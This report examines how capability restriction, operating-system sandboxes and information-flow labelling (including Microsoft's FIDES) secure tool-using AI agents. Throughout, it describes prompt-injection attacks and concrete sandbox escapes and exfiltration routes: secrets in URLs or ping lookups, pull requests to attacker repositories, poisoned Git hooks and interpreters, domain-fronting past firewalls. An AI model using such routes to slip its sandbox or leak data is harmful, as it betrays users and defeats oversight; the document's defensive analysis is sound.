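# Sandboxing and information-flow control as ways of securing tool-using language-model agents

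## Restricting what an agent can do and tracking what it knows

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function with defined arguments, such as searching a mailbox, writing a file or fetching a web page. People use agents to write software, configure systems and manage calendars, and the agent can often access their files, accounts and passwords. Securing an agent means keeping it from leaking that data or doing damage with that access, whether an outsider has tricked it or it has made a mistake.

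Two main strategies secure an agent from outside the model. Capability restriction limits what the agent can access. Information-flow control (IFC) labels data and checks where it may go. Both come from operating-systems research in the 1960s and 1970s, and both have problems when the program being secured is a language model.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

In Pirch and colleagues' description of the agent loop, the runtime, which is the software around the model, waits for an event such as a user message. It puts the request into a list of messages, together with the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, and passes the list to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the list to the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches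 a step limit.

The model's context is a list that holds the user's request alongside any text strangers wrote in the pages and messages its tools returned. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way.

A hypothetical assistant can search a mailbox, read messages and fetch web pages, but it cannot send mail or delete anything. Its user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One of them, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to find the latest password-reset code and then open a page on the attacker's website, with the code at the end of the address. The model treats these instructions as part of its task, so it searches the mailbox, finds the code and requests the page. The attacker's server returns a blank page and records the address, including the code. The user gets an ordinary summary, and the mailbox is unchanged.

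In prompt injection, instructions planted in data an agent reads steer it against its user's wishes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this happens because models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank them by source, since everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens.

How often planted text succeeds in manipulating an agent depends heavily on the model and the wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) measured whether such text could make agents disclose a secret they had been told to protect. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across wordings, with a mean of 52%, and an attacker who tried three wordings of one known method succeeded about 96% of the time. The instruction to keep the secret helped little, since removing it raised the success of reworded attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, with overlapping error intervals. A model could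 resist when its instructions listed the specific ways the secret could get out. By contrast, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) ran a live pilot with a current agent and saw no successful attacks, even without a defence. I would not take that result as strong evidence of safety, because success rates vary so much when the attacker rephrases.

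*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. Better training still helps, but any guarantee of security has to come from software that inspects each action before it happens.

### Two questions to ask of an action

Capability restriction limits which tools an agent may use on which resources. A capability here is a permission to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a folder or sending to an address, not a measure of the model's skill. One way to enforce these limits is a sandbox, an environment outside the model's control that restricts a program's files, processes and network access. For the mail assistant, the designer might remove the fetching tool or allow it to reach only a short list of websites, and either limit would apply regardless of what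 the assistant had read.

Information-flow control checks whether data may reach a given place and whether it may influence a given action. The system labels data on entry, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and checks them before each action. A confidentiality label specifies who may learn the data. An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it. In the mail example, the reset code is for the user alone, so it may not be sent to an unknown server. The decision to fetch the page also came from a stranger's message, so an integrity rule could stop the request even if the address contained no secret. Neither check requires anyone to recognise the message as an attack.

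*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent gets data, from information-flow control (IFC), which controls what happens to the data afterwards. Both are harder for agents than for conventional programs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's task is given in loose natural language and changes as the conversation goes on. A model also mixes all its inputs, which makes it hard to tell which of them an output came from.

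### Where the ideas came from

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a system that ran many programs at once. Each computation had a list of the objects it could use and the operations it could perform on each. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. They also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies to agents that make mistakes as well as those that have been hijacked.

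Least privilege does not control what a program does with data it legitimately needs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on his own data. Even if the customer withholds every file except the necessary input, the program can still pass that input to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike errors in the program's work, which show up as wrong answers.

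In one of Lampson's examples, a program that may only read files can still leak data. The system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program reads it, so an accomplice can tell whether the program has a file open by trying to open it for writing. By repeatedly opening and closing a few files, the program can transmit a stream of bits. Lampson's rule for delegation is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the system must confine that one too. The rule applies directly to agents that hand work to other agents.

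Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for control that persists after access. Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but may not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that attempted such control. One, ADEPT, labelled each output with the highest classification of anything the program had encountered while running.

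In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning turned the practice into a general theory. She observed that most access controls check immediate access to an object but ignore where information can go from there. Her model gives every object a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which. By her definition, information flows whenever one value affects another, even without copying. Suppose *b* starts at a nonzero value and a program sets it to zero only if *a* is zero. Anyone who later looks at *b* learns whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. Similarly, an agent that reads a secret can reveal something about it by whether it then makes a request.

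The older case closest to prompt injection is an accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler destroyed the records. The compiler was acting on both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

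Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that grant access to particular files. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. An agent is in the compiler's position when it holds its user's credentials and takes suggestions from strangers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues that in business systems a valid credential may grant access without establishing which actions its holder has authority to take.

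Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in 2016, however, that capabilities alone do not fully solve Hardy's problem (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*). Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly names the target, but they can fail when the adversary's influence is implicit, for instance when hostile data affects which of its permitted resources the deputy chooses. In the paper's formal model, tracking where data came from prevented these attacks. The mail assistant looks like the implicit case, since the attacker supplies only text and no new permission. But the proof covers small formal programs, and a tracking system has much less to follow in a language model.

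### Rules about combinations of permissions

Full tracking is complex, and two widely cited rules are meant to avoid the need for it. One is Willison's advice to avoid the "lethal trifecta" entirely, meaning an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to data theft. A mailbox supplies the first two, because it is private and anyone can write to it. For the third, Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click.

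Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously; a person or some other reliable check has to validate its actions. The rule covers sabotage as well as theft because [C] includes changing state.

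Meta describes three options for an email assistant. It can read mail only from trusted senders, but then it can't handle most of what people use an inbox for. It can run without any real private data, which is rarely practical outside a test environment. It can also read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which takes the user time. An agent can also change configuration midway, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it enters internal systems.

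Both rules restrict an agent's capabilities because of how information might flow. They rest on the assumption that once a session contains both hostile text and private data, anything the agent sends might leak the data on the attacker's behalf. This makes the rules easy to apply, but they also block a lot of harmless work. Meta does not offer its rule as protection against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with [B] and [C] and no hostile input can still wreck a production system by accident. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

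The rules also depend on someone classifying the tools correctly. Web search brings in outside content, so it belongs under [A], but it can also send data out through the addresses the agent visits. Meta's travel-assistant example accounts for this by barring the assistant from visiting addresses it has constructed itself.

### Three meanings of "read-only"

Tools described as read-only are the easiest to misclassify. "Read-only" can mean that a tool changes no stored state, sends nothing out, or has no harmful effect. People tend to verify the first and assume the other two.

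The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, makes this distinction. According to a post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, a tool's `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool modifies its environment, and a separate `openWorldHint` indicates whether it interacts with external entities. A fetching tool could truthfully be marked as both read-only and open-world. Yet the post gives skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of what a client might do with a read-only tool, and a client that checked only `readOnlyHint` would let the mail assistant's harmful request through without asking. The post does warn that hints are not enforcement, and that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else is in the session.

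Asking the user to approve tools may not help much either. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that people who approve a "web search" tool approve all its use, without seeing the individual addresses it will request. Interfaces also often truncate long addresses.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a past vulnerability in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it could run `ping` without approval. `ping` checks whether a machine responds, and it first looks up the machine's name. A prompt injection could make the agent read a secret key and put it in that name. The lookup would then send the key to the attacker's server without changing any stored files.

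Shavit classifies the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted injections. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write or act outwardly, and one, `get_webpage`, reads from outside. Exempting the 44 local reads from security checks did not make attacks more successful at the step where they do harm, but exempting `get_webpage` as well reduced security.

A tool that sends nothing out can still do harm, for example by deleting a folder. Even an agent that neither changes nor sends anything may follow instructions on a web page and give its user a false answer, which the user may act on. If the reader is another agent with stronger tools, the answer can pass on the attacker's instructions. Shavit's exemption for local reads is sound only because later writes and outward calls are still audited.

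### Four questions for each case

The systems, attacks and incidents that follow differ a great deal, but the same four questions apply to each:

1. What path did the data or the instruction take?
2. Would capability restriction have cut that path?
3. Would information-flow control have cut it?
4. What would the protection have cost in useful work?

In the attack on the mail assistant, a stranger's message entered the context, the assistant read a private message, and data left through a web address. A list of permitted websites would prevent this, provided the attacker could not collect data through a site on the list. But the assistant could then no longer open most of the pages that people mention in messages to its user, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* calls such lists impractical for general-purpose retrieval. IFC would also prevent the leak if the reset code kept its label after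 passing through the model. The simplest way to ensure that is to give the whole context the strictest label of anything in it. However, this leads to label creep, a gradual spread of restrictions in which one private message is enough to block every later request to an outside site, even to check the weather.

Shavit measured how well one form of capability restriction stops attacks and how often it disrupts harmless tasks. The system drafts a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything, then checks every tool call against the plan. On logged runs of an older agent, the strictest version cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version, which exempted local reads and ignored the order of steps, let 4.3% of attacks through. It raised at least a flag in 27.6% of harmless tasks and blocked a call in 8.8%. A much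 simpler defence, in which a language model selects the tools for each task in advance, let 6.5% of attacks through and lost no useful work. These figures come from replays, which assume that an agent gives up when the system withholds a call, but a live agent might try something else.

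## Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents

A coding agent is hard to restrict tool by tool because its most useful tool is the shell, which can run any program on the machine. Permission to run a project's tests, for example, also permits whatever the test scripts do. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use the operating system to limit what their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, can do. These limits apply to the running program and everything it starts, however harmless the command sounds.

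### One command inside the sandbox

Suppose a developer on Linux asks the agent to add a library to a JavaScript project, and the model requests `npm install`. This command downloads packages from a public registry and may also run scripts included in them, which the developer has not read.

The agent's runtime first decides whether the command may start. Claude Code has one mode that approves most sandboxed commands automatically and another that keeps asking the user. On Linux, the runtime then launches the command through bubblewrap, a utility that gives a program a restricted view of the machine. On a Mac, both agents use Apple's Seatbelt framework.

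Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, describes how Codex restricts a command's view of the system. Bubblewrap mounts the entire file system read-only and then makes the workspace folders writable, so an install command can save packages in the project but cannot replace a system program. The command also gets its own process list, which hides the developer's other programs from it. If Codex exits unexpectedly, the command stops too.

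To restrict network access, Claude Code runs the command in a network namespace, which has no link to the developer's network. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a relay that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. `npm` reads the proxy's address from its environment variables and requests the registry by name. The proxy checks that name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty, so the developer normally gets a prompt the first time. If the developer agrees, the proxy looks up the name and connects, unless the name leads only to a local address, such as the developer's own machine. Programs that don't use the proxy, including `ping`, cannot connect at all, so the `ping` leak described earlier would fail from inside this sandbox.

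In Codex, the same install would have no network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands run offline by default, and Codex asks the user before running one that needs a connection. A developer can allow network access for all commands, but traffic is then unrestricted unless they also enable a proxy with domain rules.

Any script that `npm` starts inherits these limits, as do shell commands from Claude Code's sub-agents, which share the parent session's sandbox settings. Claude Code thus follows Lampson's rule that a confined program's helpers must also be confined, but only for shell commands. Its own tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. Restricting shell commands to one domain therefore does not restrict the web-fetching tool.

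The remaining layer protects passwords and access tokens. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the developer has to name them. It can make a named credential unreadable or mask it. When a credential is masked, the command gets a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. `npm` could then log in to a private registry without holding the token. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental.

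The cloud versions go further by keeping some credentials away from the agent. Claude Code on the web keeps Git credentials outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches them only after checking what the agent is pushing and where. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts.

On the developer's own machine, the defaults differ in several ways:

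| | Claude Code, shell commands | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| What a command can read | The whole computer, except certain folders | On Linux, the whole file system |
| Where it can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders, in version-controlled projects |
| Network | Through the proxy, once someone or some rule approves the domain | Off |
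| Read-only files inside the workspace | Agent and editor settings, shell start-up files, Git hooks and configuration | The whole Git folder and agent settings |

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that filesystem and network limits are each weak without the other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and send them out over the network. If the agent had no network access but could write anywhere, it could change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, with network access. NVIDIA gives the example of `~/.zshrc`, whose commands run automatically when the user opens a terminal. It also warns that changing the addresses in certain settings files can redirect sensitive data to an attacker.

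By default, both agents' file limits mostly restrict writing. A sandboxed command can read nearly everything, so confidentiality depends on the network filter and on the developer remembering which credentials to hide. Allowing one broad domain can therefore expose files unrelated to it. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can let data leak out.

### What sandboxing does to approval prompts

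Without a sandbox, a coding agent relies heavily on its user's consent. Claude Code asks for permission before running most commands, and Anthropic found that constantly clicking "approve" can lead people to stop paying attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic does not explain how it counted the prompts, and the figure does not measure how many attacks sandboxing prevented. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully because there are fewer of them, but the figure does not show this either.

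OpenAI's guide gives no comparable number. It describes another way to reduce prompts, in which a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox, reach a blocked site or use a tool with side effects. The reviewer checks for data theft, searches for credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security settings. It denies the most dangerous requests, and an action does not run if the review fails or times out. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company, in its own work, combines this reviewer with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The reviewer leaves people with fewer requests to check, but it requires extra model calls and makes a security decision depend on a model again.

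The remaining prompts are often requests to weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude Code may propose running the command again outside. Depending on the settings, this retry needs approval from the user or a separate model, or runs without approval. If the user has already written a rule allowing a command such as `curl`, which transfers data over the network, that rule also approves the unsandboxed retry. Administrators can disable these retries. They can also prevent Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable. By default, it runs without one.

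Developers have practical reasons to make exceptions. Docker, which packages and runs software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database drivers. Anthropic lets developers exclude such commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the user's full access. The 84% figure doesn't account for the fact that some ordinary development work either fails in the sandbox or runs outside it.

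### What a permitted destination can receive

If the operating system and proxy work correctly, a sandboxed command cannot change files outside the permitted folders or connect directly to a host that no one has allowed. But Claude Code's proxy does not normally decrypt traffic, so it can filter only by host name and cannot distinguish a package download from an upload of the developer's keys to the same host. It also cannot determine whether a request came from the developer or from instructions planted in a project's files.

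When Anthropic announced the feature, it overstated the protection by promising that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its current documentation more accurately says that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, released in March 2026, runs the popular open-source personal agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox. NemoClaw's network rules specify which hosts the agent may contact and which programs may contact them. For example, a rule can let `git` connect to GitHub but block `curl` from doing so.

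Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw without NemoClaw, and all of them worked. The NemoClaw sandbox blocked five, including attempts to collect credentials, rewrite the agent's own code and fetch arbitrary web addresses. It did not stop an attacker from making the agent send unauthorised messages over Telegram, its permitted channel, or from extracting data from another user's session. The sandbox was much better at keeping the agent away from resources it didn't need than at controlling how it used the ones it did.

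Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, reports two further attacks by the security firm Lasso. In one, a user asked the agent to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from an attacker-controlled repository. Installing the project ran the attacker's script, which put the agent's credentials file into a pull request (a proposed change) on the attacker's GitHub repository. The programs and the destination were both on NemoClaw's approved list. In the other attack, a malicious package looked for open routes and used one to send recent shell commands to a Discord server. It also altered the file containing the agent's standing instructions, so the damage could carry over into later sessions. Pearl writes that no policy was violated and that the sandbox "behaved exactly as configured."

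Lasso tested an early alpha release of NemoClaw and first had to make four manual changes, including letting a program use the Discord route and installing GitHub's command-line tool. Pearl describes three of the four as known gaps that later versions had already closed. The experiment is therefore evidence about a plausible working set-up, not about the unmodified release.

The result also seems to conflict with Pirch and colleagues' finding that NemoClaw prevented credential theft. A likely explanation is that Lasso gave OpenClaw its own OpenAI key, stored in a file inside the sandbox, whereas NemoClaw is designed to keep such keys outside. Keeping credentials outside would have protected them, but not the source code, shell history or other files that the agent needs for its work.

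NVIDIA told Lasso that the attacks fell outside the scope of its vulnerability programme, and that NemoClaw provides sandboxes "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". NVIDIA has since tightened NemoClaw's default rules. An early version of its *Network Policies* allowed every type of request to GitHub and let any program contact Telegram. NVIDIA now leaves GitHub and messaging services out of the baseline, without giving a reason for the change, and keeps the major model providers' keys outside the sandbox. The tighter baseline would close the two routes Lasso used, but a developer who wants the agent to open pull requests has to add GitHub again. NVIDIA also offers a "Personal" setting that opens the ordinary web ports to almost any address, and it warns that an agent could then send workspace data to an arbitrary service without a prompt.

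Limiting an agent to particular GitHub repositories and branches would work better than allowing or blocking all of GitHub. The Git proxy in Claude Code on the web checks the repository and branch before it attaches the user's credential. A similar check on every route to GitHub would have stopped Lasso's pull request, because the attacker's repository was not the one the user was working on. It would not stop the agent from publishing a secret in the user's own repository if that repository is public. NVIDIA's rule for the `npm` registry also inspects requests, allowing downloads but not uploads, although a download request can still carry data in its address.

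*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) makes the same point about actions other than file transfers. A sandbox may let an agent use a payment service without checking how much it spends or who receives the money. Uchibeke, whose company develops an alternative, checks the details of each tool call against a written policy before the call runs. In a public contest, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. This shows that a strict policy can block an attack even when the model fails. It doesn't show how much legitimate work the policy would also block, and the policy doesn't check whether the content being sent is secret.

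With information-flow control, the credentials file could carry a label that allows only the user and the model provider to learn its contents. The pull request would then fail even though GitHub was an allowed destination. In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl proposes a similar system that would track which sensitive files the agent has read and block data derived from them from going to unrecognised servers. But Lasso's data went to GitHub, a recognised server, so the rule would have to distinguish between repositories and not just hosts. It would also have to recognise the data after a script had encoded it. Labelling the agent's whole context would remove the need to recognise encoded data, but it would cause label creep, since a coding agent constantly reads configuration files and would soon lose network access.

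### Files that a trusted program runs later

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways the security firm Pillar got past the protections of four coding tools: Codex, the code editor Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, without having to break the sandbox directly.

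Software projects contain many files that look like data but act as instructions, such as editor tasks, Git settings and hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically at certain moments. In one of the Cursor cases, the agent modified a project's own copy of the Python interpreter. An editor extension outside the sandbox then ran that copy while checking which Python versions were available.

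Each permission was reasonable by itself, since the agent had to write in the project folder and the editor had to read from it. Together, they let a stranger's text influence the agent, the agent influence a file, and the file control a program with the developer's full access. File permissions cannot express this integrity flow because they record who may write to a file, but not whether untrusted text influenced what was written or what another program will do with it. An integrity label would stay with the file, so the editor could refuse to run the file until a person had reviewed and endorsed it.

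One way to block this flow with capabilities is to make the dangerous files read-only, even inside the workspace. Claude Code and Codex both do this, but someone has to identify all such files in advance. Claude Code's list covers settings for several tools, shell start-up files, Git hooks and file names that could turn an ordinary folder into a Git repository. Pillar found that Cursor's path-based rules did not cover Git data stored under an unexpected name. Codex protects the whole Git folder, so fewer files have to be identified individually. But programmers routinely save sets of changes as Git commits, which writes to that folder, so committing needs an exception.

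Labels also cause a problem here, because everything an agent writes after reading an outside web page or package would count as untrusted, including the code the developer asked for. The developer will eventually run that code outside the sandbox, as the editor extension did, but on purpose. Someone therefore has to endorse the code first, and reviewing a large change takes much more effort than answering a prompt. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether a user, a repository or an agent created each file, and running automatic helpers under the same limits as the agent. Pillar sells a product that tracks such files, so it has a commercial interest in the first recommendation, but both follow from the cases it found.

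Some of Pillar's findings did not involve files that ran later. Codex judged `git show` to be read-only by its name alone, but certain arguments can make the command do more than display information. OpenAI fixed the problem in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Its documentation now says that Git options that write output or override settings need approval in the mode that asks about untrusted commands. In another case, agents could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with much broader access. Pillar lists that problem as fixed, with a single advisory for Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

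Cursor has fixed the three problems that affected it alone. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them difficult to exploit. Pillar lists no fix for either. For one of them, Google reasoned that the victim would have to fall for social engineering or trust a repository containing an injection. That reasoning is weak for a coding tool, since developers routinely open unfamiliar repositories.

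### Faults in the network filter

The filters that control outgoing traffic can also fail. Vercel Sandbox runs code in a small virtual machine. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that its firewall sits outside that machine, where the code cannot modify it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the host name the program sends at the start and checks it against the list of allowed hosts.

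Because many websites share the same servers, a program can announce one site to the firewall and then send data to another by naming that other site inside the encrypted request. Vercel acknowledges that its firewall does not prevent this by default, although many hosting providers reject such requests. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's proxy.

The security startup AIR found another gap in October 2026. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted the attacker's server and passed the data along, so the sandbox itself never communicated with a forbidden destination. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. According to AIR, Vercel said that it needed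 time and did not yet know how to fix the flaw.

Labels on tool calls would not automatically solve this problem. A system that labels tool calls detects only the request to run a program, but the data leaves in the exchange that sets up a connection. To be safe, the system would have to block a program that has read a secret from connecting to any outside server, even an approved one. Few coding tasks that need both private files and the network could be completed under this rule.

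Keeping credentials outside the sandbox also requires the software that guards them to work correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) records that the set-up process in NemoClaw versions before 0.0.18 let the host machine's environment variables into the sandbox. A prompt injection could make the agent read them and send them elsewhere.

Docker Sandboxes, a separate product for running coding agents, kept the developer's keys outside the sandbox and added them to outgoing requests, much as Claude Code's masking does. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), Docker recorded the approved destinations when a developer first accepted a third-party kit for an agent, but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could therefore direct a request to an attacker's server, and Docker would attach the real key without showing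 this in the logs. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* also describes how a kit that the developer had approved once could obtain the keys.

This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because Docker's software had the authority to use the key while the kit determined where to send it. The remedy is to tie each credential to particular destinations and check the destination every time the credential is used. Claude Code lets developers list the hosts that may receive a masked credential, but if they omit the list, its proxy will usually supply the real value to any allowed host.

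## FIDES, a planner that labels its data

Researchers at Microsoft designed FIDES to keep the safety of labelling an agent's whole context while reducing label creep. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a planner, the part of an agent's software that decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool call the model has requested, or finish. FIDES labels messages, tool results and the arguments of tool calls. Before each call, ordinary code rather than the model checks these labels to decide whether the call may run.

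### Labels and how they combine

Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Costa and colleagues write T ⊑ U, meaning trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. So T ⊔ U = U, and a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

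The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, a text that draws on both could reveal either, so only the people on both lists may read it:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A stricter label therefore has fewer names, and the label on public data has everyone's name. For this purpose, a lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a join. Denning used this structure in 1976. FIDES pairs the two kinds of label and joins each part separately.

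Each tool labels the data it returns. A search of a company database might return trusted, confidential data, while a web search might return untrusted, public data. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start as trusted and public. The context label is the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far. The model's output gets the same label because any of those inputs could have influenced it.

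### The two policies

FIDES checks tool calls against two basic policies. This report uses the policy names from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by much the same team.

- **Trusted action:** a consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the model decided on it in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

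The permitted-flow policy limits what an attacker can learn but does not prevent hijacking. A planted instruction could still make the agent send a colleague something the colleague is allowed to read. The trusted-action policy prevents the hijacking but doesn't check who receives the data.

A designer can require both policies or accept either one. Costa and colleagues accept either in their experiments for most tools that send data. The agent may send an email if the recipients are permitted to read its contents, or if the model's context was trusted when it decided to send the email. They allow the second case because users sometimes want to show a document to someone new. Deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification, and it is robust if an attacker cannot trigger it.

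### A project summary, label by label

Costa and colleagues' paper opens with a scenario in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker sent one of the emails, which contains instructions for the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

Suppose the user is Ana, her manager is Ben, and a colleague, Carla, has sent both of them a progress report. The attacker wrote only to Ana. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and in their experiments they treat the body of every email as untrusted. An agent that reads the emails directly would then have these labels:

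| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Carla's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Attacker's email | Untrusted | Ana, attacker |
| Context after reading both | Untrusted | Ana |

If the model follows the attacker's instructions and tries to forward the message, the call violates both policies, because the model generated it in an untrusted context and the attacker is not permitted to read that context's contents.

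The summary for Ben also fails both policies. The context is just as untrusted, and Ben isn't allowed to read text derived from the attacker's email because he never received that email. Any outsider could therefore block Ana's task by sending her an email that mentions the project.

### Hiding data from the model

FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails out of the context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label. If adding a field would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores the field in memory and shows the model a variable name instead, such as `#read_emails_0`, so the context label does not change. The model can use this name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the real content when the call runs.

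This is enough to forward an email, but to summarise emails, a model has to read them. FIDES uses a quarantined model for this, which has no tools and receives only the planner's question and the variables it needs. Its answer is stored in a new variable, labelled with the join of its inputs' labels. Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides only the data that would change the context label, so the planner's model can still read the rest.

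Ana's task now takes three calls:

1. The model calls the tool that reads the emails. FIDES stores their bodies in variables, and the context stays trusted.
2. The model asks the quarantined model for a summary, which FIDES stores as untrusted and readable only by Ana.
3. The model calls the email tool with Ben as the recipient and the summary variable as the body.

The summary still fails the permitted flow policy because Ben is not among its readers. But the model generated the call to send it from trusted text only, so the call satisfies trusted action, and the permissive rule requires only one of the two policies. If the designer had required both, FIDES would have blocked the email or asked Ana whether to send it.

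The attacker's instruction reached only the quarantined model, so it cannot change the recipient or send a second email. It might still make that model produce an empty or false summary, which would go to Ben.

Hiding data makes the permissive rule riskier in other cases. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. If the agent reads both emails directly, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and permitted flow stops it from going to Marco. Nobody has attacked the agent here, so labels can catch honest mistakes as well as attacks.

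If FIDES had hidden both emails, however, the context would have stayed trusted. The planner could then give both variables to the quarantined model, ask for a reply and send it to Marco, and the permissive rule would let the sales figures through. Marco could even have written an instruction to include them. Costa and colleagues assume that a disclosure chosen in a trusted context is intentional, but Alex intended only to send a reply. Requiring permitted flow for every outgoing message would prevent this disclosure, though Ana's summary would then need her approval.

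### Answers too small to carry an attack

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden data. In one of Costa and colleagues' travel tasks, the user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's ratings and reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The planner's model can open the variable and read the reviews, but the context then becomes untrusted and the trusted-action policy blocks the booking.

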